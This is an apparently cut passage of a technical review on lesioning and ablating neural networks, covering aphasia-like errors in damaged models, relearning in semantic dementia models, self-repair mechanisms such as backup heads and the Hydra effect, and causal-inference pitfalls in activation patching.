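| 50 measures, adding text statistics and confidence | 13.7% | 74.0% | 60% |
| All 166 measures, adding similarity of meaning | 14.7% | 77.7% | 57% |

Given only the rates of the seven answer types, the inverse model estimated the damaged fraction almost as well as it did with all its inputs, but it identified the damaged layer only slightly better than chance. Two lesions may produce equally many neologisms but differ in the length of those neologisms or in the damaged model's confidence when it produces them, and the seven rates don't capture these differences.

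### Testing the recovered lesion

A prediction that names the wrong layer can still be useful. Suppose the inverse model predicts layer 16 when the lesion is in layer 12. If damaging layer 16 produces the same mix of errors, the prediction identifies a sufficient cause of the behaviour, although not the actual one.

To check this, Yang and colleagues applied each predicted lesion to a fresh copy of LLaVA, ran the naming test again and compared the rates of the seven answer types with the original rates. They did this for a new set of all 4,840 combinations, made with different random choices. In 81.4% of cases the reproduction counted as high-fidelity, meaning the two sets of rates had a cosine similarity above 0.85 and a correlation above 0.90. Predictions with the right layer did no better than predictions with the wrong one.

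In another run, they replaced parts of the prediction to see which mattered:

| Lesion applied to the fresh copy | High-fidelity reproductions |
|---|---|
| Predicted layer and predicted severity | 79.9% |
| Random layer and predicted severity | 62.8% |
| Predicted layer and average severity | 42.4% |

Severity clearly mattered more than the layer, but choosing a random layer still caused a 17-point drop. Choosing a layer a few places from the correct one usually did no harm, though choosing one on the other side of the network sometimes did.

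The test is lenient about the kind of error, however. Imagine that one lesioned model names 80% of pictures correctly and makes only semantic errors, while another also names 80% correctly but makes only neologisms. Their cosine similarity is

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 0.94

and their correlation is about 0.93, so they would pass as a high-fidelity match without sharing a single type of error. For mild lesions, then, the test mostly checks the number of correct answers. That may be one reason why severity seems so important, and why more than half of the random layers passed. Comparing only the errors would be a better test of the place.

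### What redundancy between layers means

Yang and colleagues suggest that the layers are functionally redundant, meaning that equally strong damage to different layers can produce the same behaviour. A simplified case shows why this fits the results. If the 40 layers fell into groups of about seven, and lesions within a group caused identical errors, even a perfect inverse model would have to guess which layer in the group was damaged. It would be right about one time in seven, or 14%, but every lesion it proposed would reproduce the behaviour.

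Neighbouring layers probably resemble each other in this way. Damage in layer 12 and damage in layer 13 both disturb the residual stream, and the same 26 later layers then process the result. The exact layer was easiest to identify when the damage was in layers 0 to 2 (36.1% correct) and hardest when it was in layers 3 to 18 (10.0%). For the last four layers, the figure was 19.5%.

But redundancy can also mean that one layer takes over another's function when needed, and similar errors aren't good evidence of that. Consecutive layers could each do a different step of naming a picture, so that damage to any of them leads to the same wrong name even though none can replace another. Damage to the early layers of this model was also often disastrous, whereas single lesions should be harmless if other layers can take over. Self-repair by later layers may still blur the differences between sites,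 but the naming results can be explained without it.

Another possible explanation is that the inverse model lacks the measures needed to tell the layers apart, although Yang and colleagues tried two changes to its training and neither helped. Their lesions also randomly damaged attention and MLP weights across a whole layer, which may hide what is distinctive about its parts. They expect that smaller lesions, such as damage to a single attention head, might be easier to locate.

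They also gave the inverse model the error profiles of the 278 stroke survivors. Its estimates of severity and its predicted layers both differed between types of aphasia. The predicted layers averaged about 12 for Broca's aphasia (effortful, halting speech) and 23 for anomic aphasia (mainly trouble finding words). These layers aren't locations in the brain, and they aren't reliable descriptions of the errors either. Only 12 of the 166 measures exist for patients, and with those 12 the inverse model had come within five layers of the true layer only 37.5% of the time. The early layers assigned to Broca's aphasia may only reflect its severity, since early lesions do the most harm in LLaVA.

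### Does attention damage look different from MLP damage?

Errors may show which type of component is damaged better than they show which layer is damaged. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* tested this in five models with about a billion parameters each. The study set between 25% and 100% of the weights in one attention or MLP matrix to zero, then asked the model to answer questions, repeat phrases and write connected text. Another language model checked the results for 21 symptoms.

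At least one symptom appeared in 56.8% of answers after attention damage and 59.4% after MLP damage. The types of symptom differed a little more. MLP damage led more often to unclear meaning, stock phrases and drifting off the topic, while attention damage had relatively more effect on fluency and on the sound structure of words. This difference remained when the researchers compared lesions that caused similar numbers of symptoms, so severity alone didn't explain it.

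The difference between MLP and attention damage is reliable but small. The largest listed difference was 2.2 percentage points, for unclear meaning, which appeared in about 14% of the models' answers. An unclear answer is thus only about 1.2 times as likely after MLP damage as after attention damage, so telling the two apart confidently would take a great many answers. Removing a matrix completely roughly doubled the overall distance between the two symptom profiles.

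Depth also had an effect in the five small models, but neologisms were most common after damage in the first half of the network, whereas in LLaVA they were most common after damage near the end. The models, lesions, tasks and scoring all differed, so it's hard to say which of these explains the reversal. Whatever the cause, a researcher can't use a rule such as "neologisms mean late damage" from one model to locate damage in another.

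The two studies also differ on how closely the models' errors resemble human ones. The naming study compared seven broad types of answer and found close matches. The study of small models compared more specific symptoms and found large differences. Repetition loops occurred in 43.4% of model outputs and 10.9% of human ones, whereas word-finding failures occurred in 0.3% of model outputs and 22.2% of human ones. Some of the loops may have occurred because the model always chose its most likely next word. Even so, two systems' errors can match in broad type and still differ greatly in their specific symptoms.

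In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) lesioned only the MLP part of the network, so their results can't settle how lesioning it differs from lesioning attention. One of their two models was an ordinary transformer, and the other was a mixture-of-experts model, which replaces each MLP block with 64 smaller networks, called experts, and uses eight of them for each token.

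They trained copies of each model on the speech of people with Broca's aphasia or with Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but makes little sense. They then ranked the units by how strongly this training involved them, and damaged up to 2% of the top-ranked units in the original models by giving them random weights. These lesions lowered the score on a clinical language test more than did lesions to the same number of randomly chosen units. In the ordinary model, the Broca and Wernicke lesions ended up lowering the score by similar amounts. In the mixture-of-experts model, the Wernicke lesion lowered the score more, and the gap grew with the size of the lesion.

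Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that experts separate language functions more cleanly than ordinary MLP units do. That may be true, but two lesions that affect the same functions can still lower a score by different amounts if one hits more important units. The same problem applies to the random control, since units heavily involved in training are probably important for language in general. The evidence about the kind of error is one example of answers to "How are you today?", in which the mixture-of-experts model with the Broca lesion replied only "Yes". Sorting several hundred answers by type of error would show whether the two lesions cause different kinds of error.

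### When the order of errors depends on relearning

All of these methods assume that a given lesion leads to a predictable pattern of errors. Semantic dementia, a disease in which people gradually lose their knowledge of what things are, shows how much besides the location of the damage can shape that pattern. Patients first confuse similar things, such as two kinds of animal, and only later lose broader distinctions. This order doesn't necessarily mean that the disease starts where the brain stores fine detail.

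Jarvis, Klar and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Role of Relearning in Semantic Dementia*, offer another explanation. They trained a simple network to list the features of objects in a hierarchy, with broad distinctions at level 1 and the finest at level 4. They then deleted its hidden neurons step by step. One version received no further training, and the other went through 200 rounds of retraining after each deletion. The table gives errors as a percentage of those of a naive model:

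| Hidden layer | Retraining after each deletion | Error on broad distinctions | Error on fine distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | none | 58.3% | 79.9% |
| Linear | 200 rounds | 0% | 62.5% |
| Nonlinear | none | 51.5% | 84.5% |
| Nonlinear | 200 rounds | 2.8% | 62.5% |

Without retraining, the network lost broad and fine distinctions together. With retraining, it kept the broad ones almost perfectly while the fine ones disappeared.

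In a linear network that spreads each distinction over 100 hidden neurons, deleting 50 of them roughly halves every distinction, whether broad or fine. But a linear network with k hidden neurons can represent at most k independent distinctions. If too few neurons remain for all of them, retraining reduces the total error most by keeping the broad distinctions, which affect the most objects and features. The fine distinctions are lost first because retraining reassigns the remaining neurons to the broad ones.

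A threshold at the output can produce this order without relearning, even when the damage is uniform. Earlier models of the disease used such a threshold, and Jarvis and colleagues deliberately left it out. Suppose a feature counts as present when its signal is above 1, and that "is alive" has a signal of 4 and "has stripes" a signal of 1.5. Halving both gives 2 and 0.75, so the network's output for a tiger still includes "is alive" but no longer includes "has stripes".

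The network's wrong answers also depended partly on its retraining after the damage. When some objects appeared twice as often during retraining, the network began to assign their features to rarer objects in the same category, much as patients mistake unusual animals for typical ones.

The items in the original training can matter just as much. Guest and colleagues re-examined a model in which cutting connections had impaired all naming, while adding noise to the weights had impaired the naming of animals more than of man-made objects. Other researchers had linked these two patterns to two different diseases. One attempt to replicate the result succeeded and another failed because they used different training items. With the items from an earlier version of the model, cutting connections impaired the naming of man-made objects more than of animals.

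This complicates any comparison between patients and frozen models. The stroke survivors in the naming study had lived with aphasia for almost four years on average and had probably relearned some words. LLaVA was not retrained after it was lesioned, so a lesion that reproduces a patient's errors may reflect the effects of recovery as well as those of the stroke.

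## Why does the right answer often survive?

A frozen model can't relearn anything, but it often keeps giving the right answer after an ablation, sometimes even when the removed components had contributed more to that answer than any others. An early and much-studied case is GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, on the IOI task.

### The circuit that finds "Mary"

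In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) identified the attention heads GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification (IOI). They scored the model by its logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. For "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", this is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 sentences the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

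The task has a simple solution: list the names, cross out the repeated one and give the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that together do roughly this, and sorted them into seven types:

| Type of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Notes, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | Detects that the second "John" repeats an earlier word |
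| Induction | Detects the same repetition by using the previous token heads' note |
| S-inhibition | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | Attends to "Mary" and raises its logit |
| Negative name mover | Attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit |
| Backup name mover | Starts copying "Mary" to the output when the name movers are gone |

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. Most types of head had several members, so the researchers ablated all three known name movers at once to check that they hadn't missed any. They replaced the heads' outputs with averages over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although these three heads had raised it more than any others.

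Wang and colleagues then looked again for heads with a large direct effect, the amount a component's output adds to a logit without passing through later components. Several heads that had mattered little now pushed the output towards "Mary", and they labelled the eight strongest as backups. In the intact model, only four of the eight had behaved much like name movers. Two had copied both names equally, one had favoured the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subject of the latest clause. So the backups weren't all inactive copies of the name movers, and some may have been contributing a little before the ablation.

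### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a much larger model, a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which it should complete with "baseball". For each layer, they compared its direct effect on the top answer's logit with its total effect, which is the change in that logit when they ablated the layer and let everything after it respond.

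For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect. It was expected to be at least as large, because an ablation also deprives later layers of information they might need.

To find out why, they ablated one attention layer at a time, replacing its output with its outputs on 15 other prompts, and remeasured the direct effect of every later layer. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 substantially increased the contribution of attention layer 20 but hardly changed those of the other attention layers. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

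In the intact model, many late MLP blocks lowered the logit of the most likely answer, partly erasing what the attention layers had added. When McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer that promoted the answer, these blocks erased less. This reduced erasure accounted for nearly all of the compensation after an ablation at layer 23, while later attention accounted for most of it after ablations in earlier layers. For ablations in the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

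Only the first kind of compensation involves a backup component that takes over the removed layer's work. When an MLP block erases less, the loss is smaller because the block would have erased part of the removed layer's contribution anyway.

### How much of the loss later components make up

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, put both kinds into one equation:

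change in logit = −(direct effect) + self-repair

If a head adds 0.5 to the right word's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3. The equation assumes that the replacement output adds almost nothing to the logit. This approximation is usually reasonable when the replacement comes from unrelated text.

Another test used ordinary text, because IOI sentences and factual prompts are narrow and may not be typical. Individual heads were ablated in the language model Pythia-1B, using one million tokens from its training data. For many heads, the logit of the correct next token fell by less than the head's direct effect, so self-repair isn't limited to IOI or to the removal of whole layers. The repair was incomplete, since ablation still lowered the logit a little on average.

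The amount of repair varies a lot around the average. The same head could get almost no repair on one token and so much on another that the right word's logit ended up higher than before the ablation. Rushing and Nanda also removed a head with large direct effects from the smaller Pythia-410M, and found no clear relation between those effects and what happened after the removal. So a rule such as "later layers restore 70%" doesn't hold for individual heads and inputs.

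Self-repair also occurred for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, which have no attention or MLP block after them to compensate. What does come after them is normalisation. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final residual stream by a scale S, which is proportional to the length of the vector. A head's output often points roughly the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the vector. The scale falls to S′, and everything that remains counts for more:

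change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit − (S/S′) × direct effect

If the old logit is 15, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. Without the change in scale it would have fallen by 0.5, so a 2% shift in the scale makes up for more than half the loss.

However, this kind of repair can't restore a right answer that has fallen behind, because dividing the stream by a smaller number multiplies all the logits by the same factor (apart from any fixed bias terms) and leaves their order unchanged. Suppose the runner-up in this example had a logit of 14.8 and got nothing from the removed head. After the ablation, the right answer scores 14.79 and the runner-up scores 14.8 × 1.02 = 15.10. By the equation, the model has repaired 0.29 of the 0.5 logits it lost, but it now gives the wrong answer.

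Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as a rough guide because it depends on how they handled extreme cases. The ablation method also matters. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the ratio S/S′ was above 1 for 90.7% of tokens under resampling, 98.8% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of the right word even though the head had been supporting that word.

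They also traced reduced erasure to individual neurons. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, the net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the head removes both, so the logit falls by only 0.3 and the equation counts the other 0.7 as self-repair. The final MLP block of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet in over 40% of cases a single neuron made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect. That neuron varied from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for repairing a particular head on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Many other neurons also changed slightly in both directions, and their changes largely cancelled out, so a few erasing neurons are only part of the explanation.

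### Copy suppression

The negative name movers looked odd when Wang and colleagues found them, because these heads lower the right answer's logit. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained what the stronger of the two, L10H7, does on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of GPT-2 small predict a repeat of "love". L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except this behaviour, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions over a large sample of web text.

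In an IOI sentence, the right answer repeats an earlier name, such as "Mary". The name movers predict "Mary", and the negative heads push it down because it is a repeat. Without the name movers, the negative heads have less of a prediction to suppress, so they push "Mary" down less.

The backup heads respond in the opposite way. When the name movers copy a name, the backups attend to it less, and when the name movers are gone they attend to it more and raise its logit. This invented set of contributions to the logit difference shows how the two responses combine:

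| Heads | Intact model | Name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 5.2 | 0 | −5.2 |
| Negative heads | −3.0 | −1.0 | +2.0 |
| Backup heads | 1.0 | 4.0 | +3.0 |
| Everything else | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Total | 3.5 | 3.3 | −0.2 |

The name movers supply more than the whole logit difference, but removing them lowers it by only 6%. The negative heads account for 40% of the 5.0 in self-repair. The real figure in GPT-2 small was similar. Its two negative heads supplied 39% of the self-repair among attention heads.

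What activates the backups is less clear. McDougall and colleagues removed from the name movers' output the direction that raises the logit of "Mary", and most backups changed little, so something else in that output must control those backups. The negative heads also compensate for each other. When L10H7 is ablated, the second one, a layer later, still has a copied word to suppress and suppresses it more strongly.

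### When removing a group costs more than its parts

Measuring direct effects requires a model whose components add straight into the logits. A cruder test for compensation, which works on almost any network, is to remove several components together and compare the damage with the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. The difference is called the interaction.

Kousar and Zia did this in MambaVision, the image classifier that mixes Mamba and attention blocks. Removing any single block had done little harm. When they removed all the blocks of one type, accuracy fell by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the single falls. They also built size-matched nulls for whole groups. If each block gets its own shuffle, perturbations that used to point the same way no longer do, and they add up to less. (Two perturbations of length 1 make a combined change of 2 if they are aligned, but only about 1.4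 if they are perpendicular.) A fairer null therefore used one shuffle for all the blocks in a stage, which kept them aligned:

| Blocks removed | Fall in accuracy (points) | Multiple of single falls | Fall under aligned null (points) | Multiple of single null falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T, all Mamba | 3.9 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| MambaVision-T, all attention | 20.6 | 7.0 | 7.8 | 2.5 |
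| MambaVision-S, all Mamba | 3.1 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| MambaVision-S, all attention | 9.3 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| MambaVision-B, all Mamba | 2.4 | 4.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| MambaVision-B, all attention | 9.1 | 8.4 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

The nulls also did more damage together than separately, but this effect was much larger for the real ablations. In MambaVision-T, the real ablations also moved the final residual stream further than the aligned nulls did, although the perturbations at each block were the same size. Kousar and Zia conclude that blocks of the same type jointly carry information that single ablations miss.

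The evidence for pairs is much weaker. Of the 66 possible pairs in MambaVision-T, nine did significantly more damage together than separately. All nine were pairs of the same type, and seven were direct neighbours. The four strongest pairs did 0.5 to 2.2 points of extra damage, but aligned nulls reproduced most of it (0.4 to 1.3 points), and only one pair clearly exceeded its null. Nulls that shuffled each block separately showed almost no interaction, so that less careful control would have made all four pairs look like partners.

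Meyes and colleagues had found a larger effect from a pair of units in their small digit classifier. When they removed units 12 and 19 together, the network misclassified more than half of all the 6s, although it had classified those same 6s correctly after losing either unit alone. They took this as a sign that both units represent the same features. But removing one unit can't have changed the other's output, because both are in the first hidden layer and neither feeds into the other.

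This pattern in accuracy can appear without any compensation. Suppose a 6 has a margin of 2, and each of two units contributes 1.5 to it. Losing one unit leaves a margin of 0.5 and the right answer, while losing both leaves −1 and a wrong one. Only the joint loss changes accuracy, even though the effects on the margin add up exactly. This probably also explains why random perturbations compound in MambaVision. The group results there go beyond what the nulls can explain, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether later blocks responded to the loss or the removed blocks had contributed overlapping evidence.

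Removing a pair of units can also improve accuracy. When Meyes and colleagues removed units 5 and 10 together, accuracy on the digit 5 rose by 5.2 points, compared with 3.1 and 0.5 points when they removed each unit alone.

### Watching a model recover

Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, came closer to separating recovery from spare capacity. They studied six tabular foundation models, which are transformers that receive a table of labelled rows and predict the labels of new rows without further training. For each layer of each model, they trained a separate decoder that turns the layer's activity into a prediction. When they skipped a layer, they could then measure how good the prediction was after each later layer.

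Right after a layer is skipped, the prediction should be as good as usual if that layer did nothing useful, but it should get worse and then recover if later layers repair the loss. Balef and colleagues saw predictions get worse and then recover when they skipped middle and later layers, most clearly in a model called TabPFN(v2). When they skipped the first layer, most models never recovered. The two exceptions process the table more thoroughly before it reaches the first transformer layer, which suggests that the first layer usually does preparatory work that no later layer repeats.

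The main tests used tasks with two classes, so each row had only one possible wrong answer. They measured how well the models separated the classes on average, so a recovered score doesn't guarantee that the models returned to their original answer on every row.

### Where the compensation comes from

It is odd that a network can withstand losing parts that it never loses in normal use. Wang and colleagues suggested that the cause might be dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely too heavily on any of them. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation, because their Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still showed the Hydra effect. Dropout may still strengthen some forms of compensation. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, than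 in GPT-2, but the models also differ in other ways.

McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates may occasionally break a component, which would act as a kind of natural dropout. Robustness would then help the network get through training even if it brings no benefit afterwards. Nobody has confirmed this. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) does show that a related ability can develop without training on damaged examples. Small transformers trained only on clean number sequences could often continue a sequence correctly after the researchers corrupted some of its numbers. Ablating up to all eight heads in any one layer barely reduced this ability on average. But a corrupted input is a different problem from a missing component, and the same mechanism may not handle both.

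Some self-repair looks like a by-product of processes that are useful for other reasons. Normalisation is part of the architecture. Copy suppression stops a model from repeating words too confidently, and removing the direct effect of attention head L10H7 turned GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident.

Neighbouring layers may produce a similar by-product. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The contributions of adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, whereas those of layers further apart usually didn't oppose each other. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed with it. Ablating a layer should therefore also remove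 the correction that would have followed, which would count as self-repair under the equation.

The language model OLMo 7B learns this pattern during training. The pattern was absent 5% of the way through, had appeared by 21% and then grew stronger. But it was missing in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, possibly because they use dropout, which may prevent this form of compensation. The pattern therefore can't explain the backups in the IOI circuit, which is in GPT-2.

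Rushing and Nanda favour a broader account called iterative inference, in which the residual stream holds a draft of the answer and many layers improve whatever still needs improving. On this account, if several heads can copy a name, the first one copies it and later ones do not, because the name is already in the stream. If the first head is ablated, the name is still missing when the stream reaches the next capable head, so that head copies it.

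The backup heads in GPT-2 small copy names in other kinds of text, and they also start copying when they receive the stream that the name movers normally read. In the larger GPT-2 Medium, Rushing and Nanda tripled one head's output and added it to that head's own input, and the head's direct effect shrank. The head's output seems to contain a signal that the work is already done.

Fine-tuning makes the distinction between main and backup heads even less clear. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small on IOI sentences. After three passes through the data, one of the backups was behaving like a name mover in the undamaged model, and its contribution to the logits had risen from 0.4 to 1.8. The negative heads also became stronger, even though they lower the right name's logit. This shows that a backup differs little from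 a name mover, but it doesn't explain why the backup existed in the first place.

The tabular models provide a more direct test of whether layers can do the same work. Balef and colleagues trained a small model that applied a single layer up to six times. It performed almost as well as a version with six different layers, while a model that applied its single layer only once did clearly worse. Reusing the same layer was enough for these tasks, at least at this small scale.

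Iterative inference doesn't account for all the results. Rushing and Nanda point out that induction heads and previous token heads don't seem to get repaired, and that the S-inhibition heads belong to a chain of specialised steps that later layers can't easily redo. Their finding about normalisation also shows that some self-repair doesn't need a capable head. The main mechanism probably varies between models and between depths of the same model.

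### What a small ablation effect can't show

Ablating a head can have a small effect whether the head contributed a little or a lot. If ablation lowers the right answer's logit by 0.2, the head may have added 0.2 with no repair, or 0.5 with a repair of 0.3. In the invented IOI table, removing a contribution of 5.2 led to a fall of only 0.2. McGrath and colleagues argue that networks may best withstand the loss of their more important components.

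A component's direct effect on the logits doesn't settle its importance either. The S-inhibition heads act through the name movers, so their direct effect is small although the circuit depends on them. In Chinchilla, ablating early layers had large total effects, but those layers had almost no direct effect. A researcher needs to measure both the direct and total effects, and even then it can be unclear which component is responsible for an answer. If a backup produces the same answer once the name movers are ablated, it isn't obvious whether the name movers caused the answer in the intact model or merely produced it before the backup could.

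A small effect from ablating a component does not prove that a backup exists. A researcher who suspects one can test for it by conditional co-ablation, ablating the suspected backup after the first component is gone and checking whether this does more harm than when the first component is intact.

The problem may be less serious for finding circuits than it sounds. Rushing and Nanda note that a few components usually matter far more than the others, so they stand out even after substantial repair. But if two equally useful heads are near the cut-off and later layers repair only one of them, one head may be included in the circuit and the other left out.

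Self-repair also affects which wrong answers a researcher sees. Suppose an ablation removes the main evidence for "cat" from 100 photographs, and later components restore enough of it to save the answer in 90. The other ten aren't a random sample. If the repair depends on visible whiskers, it may fail mostly on cats photographed from far away in fields, which the classifier then labels "horse". The confusion table would show ten cats labeled "horse", although the removed component had nothing to do with telling cats from horses.

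## How can a backup be found if it does nothing in the intact model?

Conditional co-ablation can test whether a head is a backup, but a researcher first has to choose which of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads to test. This is hard because an idle backup can look exactly like a head that has nothing to do with the task. Philosophers face a similar problem with events that would have happened even without their actual cause.

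### Two rocks and a bottle

Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability research inherited this problem from the counterfactual theory of causation. In its simplest form, the theory is that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Researchers apply the same test to a network when they ablate a component to see what changes.

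Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by the simple test, neither throw caused the break. This is overdetermination, in which several causes act at once and each is enough on its own.

Now suppose Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was. Billy's rock does nothing, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown. This is preemption, and again the bottle breaks whichever throw we take away.

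Overdetermination and preemption can each be built from two components. In overdetermination, two neurons might each send a signal of 1 to a third, whose output levels off at 1. Silencing either neuron leaves the output at 1, and only silencing both brings it to 0. In preemption, one head might write "Mary" into the residual stream, while a second head writes "Mary" only if the name is still missing. Ablating the first head causes the second to write the name, and ablating the second changes nothing because it wasn't writing anything. Ablating one component at a time would therefore miss both neurons and both heads.

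Mueller says that simple ablation would find the first component in a case of preemption. This is true only if the backup doesn't fully make up for the ablation, and in practice it usually doesn't. A researcher can then ablate the components already found and look for others that start to matter. This makes preemption an easier problem than overdetermination, where there is no obvious place to start. But Mueller notes that, as of 2024, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so each component makes some measurable difference.

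Any idle head could be a backup, so we also risk labeling too many heads as backups. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) proposes that we treat a possible cause as preempted only if we have independent evidence for it. In a network, a second kind of intervention can provide that evidence.

### Putting a component in instead of taking it out

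Activation patching copies a component's value between runs on two prompts, as in the interchange interventions on addition. For IOI, the clean prompt could be the usual sentence about Mary and John, and the corrupted prompt could replace the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name repeats. Noising copies the component's value from the corrupted run into the clean run, so it is a form of resample ablation. Denoising copies the clean value into the corrupted run.

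Heimersheim and Nanda show that noising and denoising find different components. If either of two components is enough for the answer (an OR gate), noising one of them changes nothing, but denoising one restores the answer. If the answer needs both (an AND gate), noising either one destroys it, and denoising only one doesn't restore it. For cases without paired prompts, Mueller similarly advises injecting high activity into inactive components as well as ablating active ones.

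*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) looked for AND and OR gates in the IOI circuit. The inputs to an AND gate almost always came from heads with different functions, whereas OR gates usually connected functions in nearby layers. So nearby layers may be a sensible place to look for a backup.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, worked out exactly how the two directions differ. Write a for the clean prompt, a′ for the corrupted one, M for the component and Y for the logit difference. Y(a, M(a′)) is then the logit difference when the model runs on the clean prompt with M's value taken from the corrupted one. Three quantities follow:

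- The natural indirect effect, which noising measures, is NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)).
- The pure indirect effect, which denoising measures, is PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′).
- The mediated interaction is the difference between them, INT = NIE − PIE.

The names vary between fields. *Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects* (2024), for example, uses "total" for the indirect effect that includes the interaction.

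During noising, the rest of the model still processes the clean prompt, and its clean signals reach later layers through the residual stream. The measured effect therefore depends partly on what those signals contribute. Here are three invented components, each in a model whose logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one:

| How M combines with the rest of the model | Clean run with M corrupted | Corrupted run with M clean | NIE | PIE | INT |
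|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two add up | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Either is enough | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The name mover L9H9 (layer 9, head 9 of GPT-2 small, counting from 0) is close to the middle row. Over 1,000 pairs of prompts, its pure effect was 2.575 and its mediated interaction was −2.281, so noising gave 2.575 − 2.281 = 0.294. L9H9 ranked first of 144 heads by pure effect but only twelfth by noising. A second name mover, L9H6, had a pure effect of 1.085 and an interaction of −1.558, so noising gave −0.473, which makes the head look harmful to the task.

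Denoising alone would instead miss some heads that the intact model uses. The induction head L5H5 had a pure effect of only 0.020, although noising it reduced performance by 1.082. It helps the model detect a repeated name, but its signal is of little use unless other heads are processing the same repetition.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove a limit on how large the mediated interaction can be:

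|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (maximum curvature)

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses the component. Curvature measures how far the later layers depart from simple addition. If the prompts are nearly identical, both changes are small and the two kinds of patching agree. On a grammar task where the prompts differed by one singular or plural word, the correlation between the two rankings of heads was 0.996. It was 0.509 on IOI with unrelated names, and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 Medium.

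Using more similar prompts has the drawback of changing what the researcher can find. When the corrupted IOI prompt only swapped the two names, noising no longer ranked any of the four induction heads among the top 26. Artificial test models can also hide the problem. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 small programs that a compiler had turned into transformers, and in 99 of them the mediated interaction was practically zero everywhere, so a search method could do well on those 99 and still fail on a model with backups.

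### When removing everything does less harm

A negative mediated interaction shows that a component overlaps with something else in the model, but it doesn't identify what that is. It doesn't show, for example, that a head backs up the name movers. Three of the four backups that most resemble name movers had a negative interaction, even though ablating the name movers barely changed these heads' own effects. To connect two particular components, a researcher has to ablate them together and measure their interaction, as Kousar and Zia did with pairs of blocks. A positive interaction means that each component matters more once the other is gone, as expected of a backup, while a negative one means that each matters less, which is typical of steps in a chain.

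Vaidyanathan and colleagues found overlap of this kind in a circuit where nobody had looked for it. The prompts were sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 32. Earlier researchers had described the first few MLP blocks as mostly a chain. Ablating block 1 lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating block 2 lowered it by 0.517, a total of 0.891. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than that total. This positive interaction shows that each block partly compensates for the loss of the other.

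The same arithmetic works for large groups. On IOI, ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the 26 heads had the larger effect on 860 of the 1,000 pairs of prompts, so the result wasn't an artefact of averaging.

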